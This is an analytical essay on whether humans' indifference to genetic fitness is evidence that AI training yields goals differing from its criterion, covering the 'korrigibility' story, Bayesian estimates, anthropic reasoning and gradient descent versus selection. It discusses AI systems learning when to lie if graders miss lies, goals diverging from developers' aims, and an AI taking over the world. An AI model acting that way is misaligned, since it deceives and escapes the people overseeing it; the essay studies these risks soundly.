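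Trapaucius begins by claiming that a creator determines what a thing is for, and that it would be unnatural for a mind to act against its own purpose. Klurl answers that a mind can fully understand what its maker wanted and not care. Robots care only because their parents build them to accept correction, a trait the story calls "korrigibility", and Trapaucius wrongly assumes that all minds must have it.

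He then tries to reach the same conclusion by considering natural selection. He says selection would benefit if its creatures deferred to it as soon as they discovered it. Klurl replies that selection has no foresight. It kept the creatures whose ancestors reproduced best in past conditions, and none of those ancestors had faced a situation where deferring to natural selection would have helped. Humans have known about selection since Darwin and still don't defer to it, which supports Klurl's argument.

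Trapaucius has better evidence for his next argument, since he has watched young fleshlings obey their parents and learn from them. He concludes that they defer to whatever caused them to exist, which includes him. Klurl suggests that several separate instincts could produce the same behaviour: love for close relatives, imitation of adults, and respect for what older people know. These instincts would lead a child to listen to her mother, but they might not make her obey a stranger in a spaceship who demands iridium.

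Klurl adds that robots always obey their parents, while fleshlings obey theirs only sometimes. Trapaucius attributes the exceptions to error, since fleshlings cannot reliably multiply large numbers either. Klurl objects that someone who treats every exception as an error could never discover that he was wrong.

Trapaucius could have settled the question by recording which orders children disobeyed. Children who were trying to obey and making mistakes would disobey equally easy orders about equally often, whereas children with interests of their own would more often disobey orders that served their parents at their expense. For example, a boy would ignore his mother more often when she told him to give his sister the larger piece of meat than when she told him to keep away from a cliff.

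Trapaucius finally argues that scientists should prefer the simpler theory, and that "korrigible, with errors" is simpler than a mixture of three instincts that nobody has described exactly. Klurl replies that korrigibility is a single word to robots because they already carry the many-kilobyte program for it, and that Trapaucius should count the length of that program, including the parts his own mind supplies without his noticing. Similarly, "polite" is a short word in English, but explaining politeness to a creature that had never lived among people would take a very long list of instructions.

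To show how familiar ideas mislead, Klurl describes simulated foxes that feed on rabbits. If the foxes eat too many, the rabbits die out and the foxes starve. Trapaucius predicts that the foxes will evolve to restrain themselves, as a sensible designer would arrange, because groups of restrained foxes will outlast greedy groups. But a fox that holds back leaves fewer young than its greedier neighbours, and under ordinary conditions this disadvantage far outweighs the benefit to the group. When experimenters favoured slow-growing groups, some individuals did breed less, but others ate their neighbours' young. Trapaucius had started from the outcome he liked and then looked for a reason selection would produce it.

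Klurl accepts that selection is not random and that it made children likely to heed their parents, but he asks how far this narrows the possibilities. Suppose korrigibility is ten times as probable as any single alternative, but there are 1,000 good alternatives. Its probability is then 10 divided by 1,010, or about 1 per cent. With only ten alternatives, it would be 50 per cent. The biologist had a similar problem with ice cream, because many foods fitted what she knew roughly as well as the right one.

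The number of alternatives depends on what someone needs to predict. Trapaucius objects that planets might also follow a million laws other than gravity, yet they don't fly off into space. Klurl answers that planets obey one law very precisely, and fleshlings don't. A reader of the story pointed out that Newton's law of gravity is only an approximation, but was good enough to land people on the Moon. If all the likely alternatives to korrigibility led the fleshlings to do what Trapaucius wanted, it would not matter to him which one was true. Another reader thought Trapaucius might have got some of what he wanted, because at least a few people would volunteer to let a robot change their goals if it announced itself as humanity's creator.

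When the robots arrive, they find that humans have nuclear weapons and religions. Trapaucius takes the religions as proof that humans will obey their creator. Klurl thinks humans may have built the idea of a supreme parent out of feelings for their real parents, and that they may not recognise Trapaucius as the being they had in mind. The robots then seize a woman named Karissa Sivar and question her. She gives the answers she thinks will keep her safe, and Trapaucius counts her compliance as further evidence, although fear could have produced the same answers as obedience.

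### Whether the author stacked the deck

Klurl names love, imitation and respect before he has met a human, and fears nuclear weapons before he has seen any. Both guesses are correct, but one reader argued that this is only because the author knew what Earth is like. In a parody the reader wrote to illustrate the problem, one character worries that a random machine will print 8,888,888,888. A friend says this is very unlikely, but defends that view with increasingly silly arguments. The machine then prints the number. The worrier was right that the arguments were bad, but the number came up by luck.

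Another reader answered that Klurl mostly says that Trapaucius is overconfident. Klurl offers love and respect as possibilities that Trapaucius has no right to rule out, and says that it is sometimes better to admit ignorance. If Yudkowsky had used invented motives instead, a sceptic could have doubted whether any creature could have them. The critic still objected that Klurl acts on his fears by hurrying to the planet and paying for the ship's defences, and that a reader who sees him repeatedly proved right will naturally conclude that he had good reasons to expect these particular outcomes.

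The defence works against Trapaucius's claim that creatures must adopt their maker's goals, because one real species that does not is enough to refute it. But one example cannot show how often evolved creatures would turn out that way, and Yudkowsky had to choose one outcome for his story.

Another reader noticed that Klurl's success undercuts his own argument. He arrives at love by reasoning that parents and children share genes, so selection should make them care about each other. If a robot with no experience of animals can get that close, human motives are not as hard to guess as he suggests. Yudkowsky knew the answer when he wrote Klurl's guesses, so they are weak evidence that human motives were predictable, just as they are weak evidence of danger. But the reasoning from shared genes is sound, and the alien biologist could have used it too.

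### Accidents of primate history

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the unpredictability of human motives more directly in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book. They begin with the fact that people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. Our ancestors had to guess what the people around them were thinking, and the one good model each of them had was his own brain. So they came to predict others by imagining themselves in the others' place. The imagined pain was not completely separate from real pain, and this overlap grew into sympathy.

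A different evolutionary history could have produced different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Selection might have made them care about relatives in proportion to the genes they shared, and cooperate with everyone else only by explicit agreement. An intelligent species that lived like ants might never have needed friendship. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders such as us.

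They think accidents of culture also shaped human values. The belief that one God made all human beings helped to end slavery in most of the world, and they doubt that people would have come to value everyone equally regardless of which religions they adopted. An observer watching early humans on the savannah would have had to foresee those religions to predict modern morality.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* gives a similar account of love, friendship and the sense of beauty, in which evolution's simple criterion "shattered into a thousand values". But it also offers a general reason for each. Mothers love children who carry their genes, for instance, and a person with loyal friends is more formidable than one whose allies leave when things go badly. These reasons would apply to many other species.

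*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, San Diego* (December 2025) gives much more weight to such general reasons. Millidge argues that competition favours cooperation because a group that works together can defeat individuals who do not. Affection and friendship keep partners together, play and curiosity lead animals to explore, and anger and envy lead them to punish cheats. He thinks many animals have versions of these drives and that other societies of competing agents might develop similar values.

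A standard puzzle from game theory illustrates part of the reasoning. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose your partner cooperates in the first round and then copies your previous move. You get more by cheating in a single round, 5 points instead of 3, but over ten rounds you get 14 points by always cheating and 30 by always cooperating.

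Millidge says that cooperative values need conditions such as agents meeting repeatedly, remembering one another, having roughly equal power, and being unable to work out exactly when cheating would pay. A creature that could do that calculation every time might cooperate constantly without feeling any loyalty. Such a creature would be close to the mathematical aliens of *Human Values Are Contingent*, and the two views differ mainly on how often evolution would produce creatures that fit Millidge's conditions.

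### What other social animals want

Other animals offer a partial test, because many evolved under similar pressures. Female vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for hungry roost mates. They feed unrelated bats as well as relatives, and are more likely to help those that have fed them before. In laboratory experiments, rats have learned to open a small cage holding another rat. Some researchers think the rats wanted to relieve the other's distress, and others think they wanted company. In either case, the rats probably didn't need a primate's ability to imagine what others think.

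But bats, rats and humans are all mammals and may have inherited the foundations of these feelings from the same ancestors, so the similarity does not show that such feelings evolve easily. Birds are better evidence because their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. Ravens form lasting bonds with particular companions, support them in fights and play with objects they have no use for. Male bowerbirds build elaborate structures and decorate them with carefully arranged flowers, shells and bits of plastic to attract females. The last ancestor we shared with birds probably did none of these things, so similar behaviors in birds and humans probably evolved separately.

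Octopuses separated from our line earlier still, well over 500 million years ago. Some captive octopuses have repeatedly blown a floating bottle around their tank with jets of water, apparently in play. But most octopuses live alone, and in many species the mother dies around when her eggs hatch. So octopuses seem to share our curiosity but have little like our family affection. Millidge's conditions would lead us to expect this of an animal that rarely deals with the same neighbours twice.

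Social insects show that cooperation need not involve anything we would recognise as friendship. Most ants identify nestmates by a smell the whole colony shares, and treat them all much alike. In honeybee colonies, workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, which leaves nearly all reproduction to the queen. This punishes cheating very effectively, but we need not suppose the workers are angry. A biologist who predicted that bees would cooperate and punish cheating would be right, but would probably be wrong to add that they feel loyalty and indignation.

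A reader of Millidge's talk made a similar point by comparing a crab's leg with a mouse's. An engineer could have predicted that both animals would need something to walk on, but their legs are built quite differently. Another reader noted that "affection" can mean anything from linking certain companions with food to the full set of habits and feelings of a human friendship. Simple forms of affection may be common among social animals. The human form includes grief for the dead and loyalty to friends who can no longer help us, and there is much less reason to expect these elsewhere.

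Even closely related species can treat their neighbours very differently. Chimpanzees and bonobos had a common ancestor within roughly the last two million years. Both live in groups, form friendships and compete for rank. Male chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory and sometimes kill members of other groups, whereas bonobo groups often mingle peacefully and sometimes share food. The alien biologist could have predicted that both species would care about companions and rank, but she would have needed to know much more about each species to predict how it would treat strangers.

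## How much a single case can prove

Natural selection shaped humans for fitness, but hardly any of them want fitness for its own sake. People have drawn three conclusions from this about selection in general. The possibility claim is that selecting agents for X does not guarantee that they will have X as a terminal goal. The frequency claim is that selection usually fails to give capable agents that goal. The harm claim is that it fails in ways that are bad for whoever wanted X.

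The single case of humans is enough to establish the possibility claim, just as one late letter is enough to refute a postmaster who says that letters are never late. But one late letter is little evidence of how often letters are late, and no evidence of whether the delays have cost anyone money. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* criticizes the comparison between evolution and AI training on many grounds, but even it accepts the possibility claim, though it holds that evolution supports nothing much stronger.

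The possibility claim and the frequency claim are easy to confuse. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala sums up the usual argument as concluding that we "shouldn't expect" an AI optimized for X to optimize explicitly for X. This could mean that we should not count on it, which follows from the possibility claim, or that we should expect the AI not to do so, which requires the frequency claim.

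### Estimating a rate from one case

Of the capable agents that selection processes might produce, let r be the proportion that adopt the selection criterion as a terminal goal. The possibility claim is that r is less than 1, and the frequency claim is that r is less than 1/2.

Suppose an observer treats every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Her average estimate is 1/2. She then learns that one agent, humanity, did not adopt its criterion. The probability of such a failure is 1 − r, so she should now weight each value of r in proportion to 1 − r. Her average estimate falls to 1/3, but she can be 95 per cent sure only that r lies between about 0.01 and 0.84.

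The probability of the frequency claim rises from 50 to 75 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 3, compared with 9 for the wet pavement as evidence of rain. The observer would still not be very surprised to find that four in five capable agents adopt their criterion and that humans are among the exceptions.

If she cares about agents quite unlike humans, she should give the case less weight. Suppose she counts it as only 0.3 of an observation, and so weights each value of r by (1 − r) to the power 0.3. The average is then about 0.43, and the probability of the frequency claim rises only to about 59 per cent. Nobody has measured how similar the cases are, so 0.3 is a guess. A weight of 0.1 would give an average of 0.48, and 0.6 would give 0.38.

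The result also depends on what she believed at the start. Suppose she had thought there was an even chance that selection always instils its criterion, as a kind of law, and otherwise had no idea what r was. Her average estimate of r would have been 0.75, and the human case would refute the law and lower that average to 1/3. Someone who starts out like Trapaucius, the robot who assumed that creatures must adopt their maker's goals, can therefore learn a lot from the human case.

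Someone who already doubted the selection inference learns much less from the human case. Hubinger and colleagues argued on general grounds that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. If an observer had concluded from this that r was about 0.1, as firmly as if she had already seen ten cases, the human case would lower her estimate only to 0.09. A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly describes evolution as one piece of evidence for an abstract argument that does not mention evolution.

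An observer who began with no idea would need to see five failures and no successes before the whole 95 per cent interval fell below 1/2. If each failure counted as 0.3 of an observation, the observer would need to see fifteen.

### What counts as a case

Counting other species, such as squirrels, doesn't change the estimate of r, just as the newspaper didn't change the probability of rain. None of these millions of species appears to want fitness for its own sake, but a squirrel has no concept of fitness, so it would lack this goal no matter how often selection instilled it in creatures that could understand it.

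Dogs are a more useful comparison because they can want friendly contact with people, which is close to what breeders selected for. But they are not very capable. If the observer counts dogs as 0.3 of a success and humans as 0.3 of a failure, her average returns to 1/2.

The objection about squirrels partly applies to humans, since our ancestors also lacked the concept while selection was shaping their desires. The human case is good evidence about whether a creature whose desires are already in place will adopt its selection criterion once it discovers it, but much weaker evidence about a creature that understood the criterion while selection was shaping its desires.

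It might seem that eight billion people make eight billion cases. But suppose a woman wants to know whether a certain make of oven burns bread, and she bakes a thousand loaves in her own. If they all burn, she knows a great deal about her oven, but she has still tested only one. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n observations come from one group, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group, they are worth about

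n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With a ρ of 0.5, eight billion people are worth about two cases, and with a ρ of 0.9 they are worth about 1.1. People share nearly all of their evolutionary history, so for this question ρ must be high.

Pope thinks individual people provide a great many cases for a different question, which is how a person's innate rewards and experiences lead to adult values. He once estimated that these cases should supply about 60 per cent of our evidence on how goals relate to the criteria that shape them, and evolution about 4 per cent. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning. People are not fully independent cases, though, because they share most of their innate rewards.

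People may also cite humans because the mismatch is so striking. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* illustrates selection effects with a telephone poll, which cannot reveal the opinions of people without telephones. Examples that people remember can be just as unrepresentative. Suppose natural selection fails either 10 per cent of the time or 50 per cent of the time. One failure in a case chosen at random favours the higher rate by a factor of 5. But a writer who searches ten cases for a failure to report has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one at the lower rate and a 99.9 per cent chance at the higher. The resulting example favours the higher rate by a factor of only about 1.5.

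This worry has limited force for humans as a species, because there were no other general intelligences to choose from. A researcher who had to choose a case before knowing its outcome would also have chosen humans.

People can choose which part of the human case to emphasize. Selection favoured people who avoided setting themselves on fire, and people do want to avoid it, even around gas stoves, which their distant ancestors never saw. If this were the standard example, the human case would be known as a success for selection. A good reason to use fitness instead is that it explains why selection favoured a fear of fire. But an estimate of how often selection instils what it favours should count the fear of fire as well.

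### Our own existence as evidence

Sometimes the people who draw a conclusion would not exist if things had gone differently. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this problem in an argument about capability. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, had argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too before long.

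The argument assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. Under either hypothesis, every civilization that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. It is therefore unclear whether finding this on Earth is evidence for the first hypothesis.

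The answer depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two leading views with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a numbered room. You know all this and discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

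On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption is that your existence also favours hypotheses on which more people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning the number then brings the odds back to even.

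The self-indication assumption favours easy intelligence over hard intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, because there would be that many more planets with people like us if intelligence were easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepted the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is easy to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. Some people will see such confidence as a reason to reject the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence alone is not evidence for either hypothesis, so we need evidence that observers were not bound to find.

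*Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) suggests that only evolutionary steps outside our own ancestry can be argued to be probable, because every step within it had to happen for us to be here. Shulman and Bostrom give echolocation as an example. If we initially think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, because humans could have evolved without it.

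They apply the same reasoning to clever animals. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also developed much of their intelligence separately from us. This is evidence that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever brain doesn't take extraordinary luck. But evolving the nervous system in the first place, or going from there to human intelligence, may still have taken such luck.

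The timing of evolution provides further evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain habitable for another 1.1 billion or so. If intelligence required n steps that would each normally take longer than the planet's habitable life, the probability of completing them all within a given time is roughly proportional to that time raised to the power n. With seven such steps, only (4.5/5.6)^7, or about a fifth, of the planets that ever produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. With a hundred steps, almost none would have. Our early arrival is therefore evidence against many such steps, but not against a few.

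Goals are different, because a civilization must be intelligent to ask these questions but need not be indifferent to fitness. A species that wanted fitness for its own sake could also study its origins and conclude that the selection inference had worked. We were not bound to find a failure, so the one we found is still evidence about r.

The evidence could be biased, though, if a species' goals affect how likely it is to ask the question. Suppose r is either 0.5 or 0.9. If all intelligent species are equally likely to ask, a failure favours 0.5 by a factor of 5. But if only a tenth of the species that want fitness ever take up science, because the rest spend their time raising children, then failures make up 91 per cent of the species that ask if r is 0.5 and 53 per cent if r is 0.9. Our own case then favours 0.5 by a factor of only about 1.7. The bias could also go the other way if species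 that want fitness have far larger populations. A random observer would then probably belong to one of them, so the fact that we don't would be stronger evidence that they are rare.

The bias is more serious for goals that helped our ancestors become intelligent. If no species can develop science without curiosity and a liking for company, every species that studies the origin of its goals will have both traits, however rare they are among evolved animals. A captive octopus that plays with a bottle is therefore better evidence that curiosity evolves easily than any number of curious humans. We can't check whether other animals have fitness as a goal, because no other animal that we know of can form the idea.

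### Whether the failure did any harm

The harm claim requires someone who wanted X, but natural selection does not want anything. We can still imagine someone who used selection because they wanted human genes to spread, and ask how disappointed they would be.

By Cannell's count of human genes, humans have done very well at what evolution selects for. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, Cannell adds that people have remade the world to get what they want, so however far those wants are from fitness, the difference cannot have reduced human fitness much so far.

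TekhneMakre replies that this is the wrong kind of success to count. People develop technology because it helps them get almost anything they want, and the population has grown along the way. Their real goals will become clear only when they have enough power to stop doing things that are merely useful. He expects human genes to do badly then, and says he hopes to end the era in which copies of DNA keep increasing. Cannell objects that this is a prediction, so it cannot serve as evidence from the past.

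Cannell thinks the outcome depends on how many people share power, because individual departures from fitness can partly cancel out in a large population. If a single medieval person had taken over the world by magic, he estimates a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness. He finds even those odds alarming for an AI that takes over the world, though he thinks such a takeover unlikely.

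How badly selection failed also depends on how we describe X. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that selection favours the spread of inherited traits rather than of DNA molecules. An animal that filled its cells with spare copies of its genome would have more DNA but no more descendants. The essay argues that most people want a future containing people much like themselves, and so want roughly what selection favoured. This overstates the match, because selection favours a person's traits over those of his rivals, and few people mind whether future children have their traits or a neighbour's. One reader judged that we produce babies much better than chance would but much worse than we could, and that whether this counts as a success is a matter of interpretation.

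Violence may be a better test, because it is closer to something an AI developer would worry about. A participant in an online discussion of these arguments noted that, on high estimates, our ancestors killed an average of about 0.25 people each, while people who killed at random were often killed or driven out. Most people today are very reluctant to kill, but the reluctance gives way when the incentives are strong enough, a few people barely feel it, and it is weaker when killing by drone strike than with a rock. The participant gave selection a B minus for this result. Another participant thought even this assessment was too reassuring unless AI systems face the same sorts of situations as our ancestors did.

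The same participant asked what we should have thought if humans had turned out to care only about spreading their genes, and found that more worrying. This is a difficulty for the harm claim, because if an observation should make us more worried, its opposite should make us less worried. Otherwise we could have become more worried without making the observation.

An agent that pursues its selection criterion exactly is dangerous if its maker chose the wrong criterion, as the breeders who ended up with aggressive hens did. An agent can also acquire other goals, which makes it dangerous if they conflict with its maker's. Humans are some evidence that agents commonly acquire other goals, but this does not show that such agents are more dangerous than those that pursue their criterion exactly.

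### Whether a case still counts once we understand it

Pope rejects the human case on different grounds in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow and its earlier good behaviour does not carry over. People who predict it often point to the sudden growth of human abilities. Pope attributes that growth to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned. He argues that if we understand the mechanism behind a past event, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we have no reason to cite the event when forecasting AI. He makes the same argument about humans' failure to pursue fitness, which he attributes to features of evolution that AI training lacks.

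Pope illustrates this with a story about engineers who want to build reliable cars. Somebody warns them that their cars may explode, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Pope says the engineers have learned almost nothing about their own cars. Ordinary cars can catch fire too, but an engineer who studied EVO-Inc.'s crashes might put armour between the driver and the wheels and neglect the fuel tank.

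The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes, the groups of past cases people use to predict a new one. Past cases nearly always differ from the new one in their causes. He added that if a major company had come to dominate the car market with landmines for hubcaps, this would be valuable information about whether to trust companies to notice obvious dangers. He also imagined a world in which civilization had taken millions of years to develop and people consciously pursued their genetic fitness. He argued that people in that world would surely be less worried about AI, so people in ours should be more worried.

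Pope replied that the jump in human abilities supports a general tendency for abilities to jump, in both evolution and AI, only if the human jump would have been unlikely without that tendency. He thinks the special features of evolution made it almost certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. He regards Mowshowitz's imagined world as close to impossible. He added that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other. For example, he can't learn anything about North Korea's nuclear weapons from the dust on his pillow. Evolution and AI do share some causes, but he thinks those causes play such different roles that what we learn from one has only obvious implications for the other.

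Mowshowitz accepted that he had read Pope's original claim too strongly, and that there is no reason to cite a result that was bound to happen. But he thought most people find the causes far from obvious until they see the result.

Much of the dispute is about how confident to be in Pope's explanation, as a calculation shows. Suppose someone gives the general tendency a probability of 30 per cent, and thinks the human jump was certain if the tendency exists. If she is sure that Pope's explanation made the jump certain even without the tendency, her probability stays at 30 per cent. Suppose instead that she is only 80 per cent sure of his explanation, and thinks that if both it and the tendency are absent, the jump had a 30 per cent chance. The jump's probability without the tendency is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.86, and her probability for the tendency rises to about 33 per cent. In Mowshowitz's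 imagined world it would have fallen to zero, since she thought the tendency made a jump certain. He is therefore right that the opposite observation would have changed people's minds, but the actual one should change them only slightly, because nearly everyone should have expected it.

The same calculation applies to human goals. If we do not pursue fitness solely because our ancestors lacked the concept of it, then our failure to pursue it was almost certain, regardless of what agents with the concept do. The economists' models make this explanation less complete, because they give reasons why wanting fitness might have been a disadvantage even to creatures that could want it. An observer who takes those models seriously should give the human case more weight when thinking about other limited agents.

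*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that direct evidence can make a broad comparison unnecessary. For example, most wars kill fewer than a million people, which is a reasonable starting point for predicting the death toll of the next war. It would be absurd to use it to estimate deaths in the Russia-Ukraine war, because almost any report from that war is better evidence. The essay concedes that the comparison with evolution might have been reasonable in 2005, but argues that researchers can now test AI systems directly.

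Suppose tests of forty capable systems had shown that twenty had adopted the training criterion as a terminal goal. Counting humans as one more full failure would lower the observer's average only from 0.50 to 0.49. But if the systems she wants to predict are much more capable than those forty, or trained differently, she has to give those tests less weight too.

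## Where natural selection and AI training differ

How much the human case can teach us about AI depends on how closely AI training resembles natural selection. So far, the weight given to the human case has been a guess, such as counting humanity as 0.3 of an observation. Comparing how the two processes work gives a better basis for choosing that weight.

### What the two processes share

Gradient descent calculates which direction of change would improve the score fastest. Under some assumptions, natural selection moves in the same direction on average, but without calculating it.

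Suppose a genome consists of two numbers, and fitness rises twice as steeply with the first as with the second. Fitness then increases fastest in the direction called the gradient, which adds two to the first number for every one added to the second. Now suppose each mutation slightly raises or lowers one of the numbers, with all four changes equally likely, and each mutant competes against an unmutated sibling. Mutants win 60 per cent of the time if the mutation raised the first number and 40 per cent if it lowered it, compared with 55 and 45 per cent for the second number. Among the winning mutants, 30 per cent have a higher first number and 20 per cent a lower one, while 27.5 per cent have a higher second number and 22.5 per cent a lower one. On average, the winners' first number is therefore higher by 0.10 of a mutation's size and their second by 0.05, the same two-to-one ratio as the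 gradient.

The general proof has the same structure. Let x be the genome, f its fitness and m a mutation. The mutant's chance of winning depends on f(x + m) − f(x), which for a very small mutation is approximately m · ∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the gradient. Mutations that are mirror images across the gradient are equally likely to win, so their components perpendicular to the gradient cancel, and the average step points along the gradient.

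The proof assumes that the relation between genome and fitness stays fixed, that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and that each animal has one parent. A second version allows sexual reproduction, provided genes mix thoroughly and mutations are too small to affect one another's chances. Real selection doesn't fully satisfy any of these assumptions. For example, the relation between genome and fitness changes as an animal's rivals, prey and parasites evolve, so real selection is in some ways more like training a chess program by having it play against copies of itself.

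A critic of the proof objected that chance enters the two processes differently. In gradient descent, chance comes from the choice of training examples, and one example can push thousands of parameters in a coordinated way, whereas in the proof chance affects each direction separately. The critic also found the result unsurprising, because any method that only compares nearby scores must follow the gradient on average when nothing else distinguishes one direction from another.

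The similarity therefore shows only that neither process can distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in the conditions of selection, as with the maze agent that might have wanted either doors or red things. Which of those goals an agent acquires depends on details that the proof leaves out, and the two processes differ in those details.

### What each process adjusts

Natural selection changes genomes. A genome builds a brain, which then spends decades learning what to believe and want. Gradient descent directly changes the parameters of the network that does the thinking.

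In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that this difference explains why humans ended up with goals so far from fitness. If a brain makes just two updates a second and a generation lasts twenty years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates before selection slightly changes the species' mix of genes. Those updates follow the brain's own training objective, which Pope describes as a combination of sensory prediction and innate rewards. That objective does not include fitness, and selection cannot correct a child who starts to want things that will not help her reproduce.

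To repeat what happened in human evolution, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective left out what the developer wanted, give it about a billion times more learning than the process that built it, and then not intervene. Pope thinks this would be a terrible idea even for someone who cared only about building capable systems. If his argument is right, a system's goals are much more likely to match the selection criterion in AI training than they were in evolution.

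Pope also rejects the common description of humans as a system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then used in the modern one. People born today learn from modern experience. A forager of fifty thousand years ago and an office worker are, in his terms, different training runs of the same kind of learner. The differences in their behaviour therefore do not show how a system behaves in new conditions after its training has ended.

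This point is weaker for changes that people make as adults. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and millions of women who had grown up without it began taking it within a few years. They were still learning, but most already knew that they wanted sex and did not want another baby that year. The pill let them satisfy both wants. An AI system that gains new powers after training would be in a similar position.

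Others object that even a process that could adjust every connection in the brain would correct only the behaviour that appeared during selection. People's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions would still depend on which goals had produced the right behaviour until then. The objection is sound, but part of Pope's argument still holds. In evolution, the selection criterion had to act through a genome, then innate rewards, then a lifetime of learning, and a mismatch could arise at each stage. Gradient descent has fewer stages at which a mismatch can arise.

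AI developers may add some of those stages back. A language model can learn a new task from its prompt without any change to its parameters, and some readers of Pope compare this with a person's learning over a lifetime. One of them suggested that a model reasoning at great length about a hard problem comes close to meeting Pope's conditions, because the training process does not supervise each step. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) asked why people compare evolution with gradient descent at all. One reply was that future systems may do much more learning of this kind, which might make evolution a better comparison than it is now.

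Pope's explanation of the sudden growth of human abilities, which he and Mowshowitz argued about, relies on the same two-level picture. Pope says that what most animals learn is lost when they die, but that even if only a ten-thousandth of what each human generation learns survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit considers this account of evolution speculative at best. Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers' hormones affect their young before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In two areas of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which should make imitation easy. If passing on more of what they learned would have helped animals so much, and they already had the means, it is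 puzzling that they went so long without doing it.

Kulveit suggests that the important event may have been the start of culture as a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and compete. To show how this differs from Pope's account, he imagines a world where anyone who repeats a certain 128-bit string can cast a spell that raises fitness by half. Our ancestors could have had more than enough capacity to pass on the string long before anyone found it. A commenter replied that imitation and dams are far weaker than speech because they do not convey why something works. The commenter concluded that Pope could keep most of his argument by saying that other animals do not build on what earlier generations learned.

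Kulveit's correction weakens Pope's forecast about abilities more than his claim about goals. The brain's innate rewards are not defined in terms of fitness, whether culture began with a wider channel for passing on knowledge or with a lucky discovery. But if culture is itself an evolutionary process, it also helps to shape what people want, and it favours ideas that spread. A vow of celibacy, for example, can spread through a monastery's teaching even though the monks have no children. So part of the mismatch between human goals and fitness may come from a second selection process with a different criterion, and that process has no obvious counterpart in a single training run.

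### How much information gets through

Each letter of DNA is one of four, so it holds two bits, and the three billion letters of the human genome hold about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Selection adds information to the genome slowly. If half the young in each generation survive to breed, selection can at best pick the better half, which adds one bit. Sexual reproduction can raise this limit, but Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, estimate that selection on our ancestors could add only a handful of bits per generation.

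Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the human genome. After every batch of text, gradient descent calculates how a slight change to each parameter would have affected the model's predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that gradient descent learns much more from a thousand batches than natural selection adds to genes in a thousand generations.

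They think this difference makes AI less likely to turn out honest. Our ancestors benefited from seeming honest and friendly. Genes couldn't hold a complete guide to lying, and people had to seem honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. Really caring about honesty was a simple solution that fitted into a few genes. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it has less need for a simple solution.

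Suppose a man deals with the same forty neighbours all his life. An inclination to tell the truth would serve him nearly as well as possible. He could do slightly better by lying at the right moments, but only if he knew who talks to whom, who forgets and which stories people can check. If his genome has room for only one more inclination, natural selection will make him honest. Training could teach a neural network with room for thousands of rules both to tell the truth and when to lie, if whoever scored it failed to notice the lies.

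In this example, the man's desire to be honest for its own sake is a mismatch between criterion and goal, though one we like. Selection favoured the benefits of a good reputation, and the man came to want honesty, which usually brought them. If developers wanted honesty but rewarded answers that looked honest, a wider channel might bring an AI's goals closer to its criterion and further from what the developers wanted. The egg breeders had the same problem with their aggressive hens.

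Yudkowsky and Soares do not think developers could solve this by imitating the conditions in which humans evolved. Current models learn by predicting human text and solving artificial problems, neither of which resembles life in a band of foragers. Even a simulated tribe would lack causes of human friendship that biologists have not yet discovered. Evolution did not make most animals friendly in the way humans are. Male lions, for example, routinely kill cubs fathered by other males.

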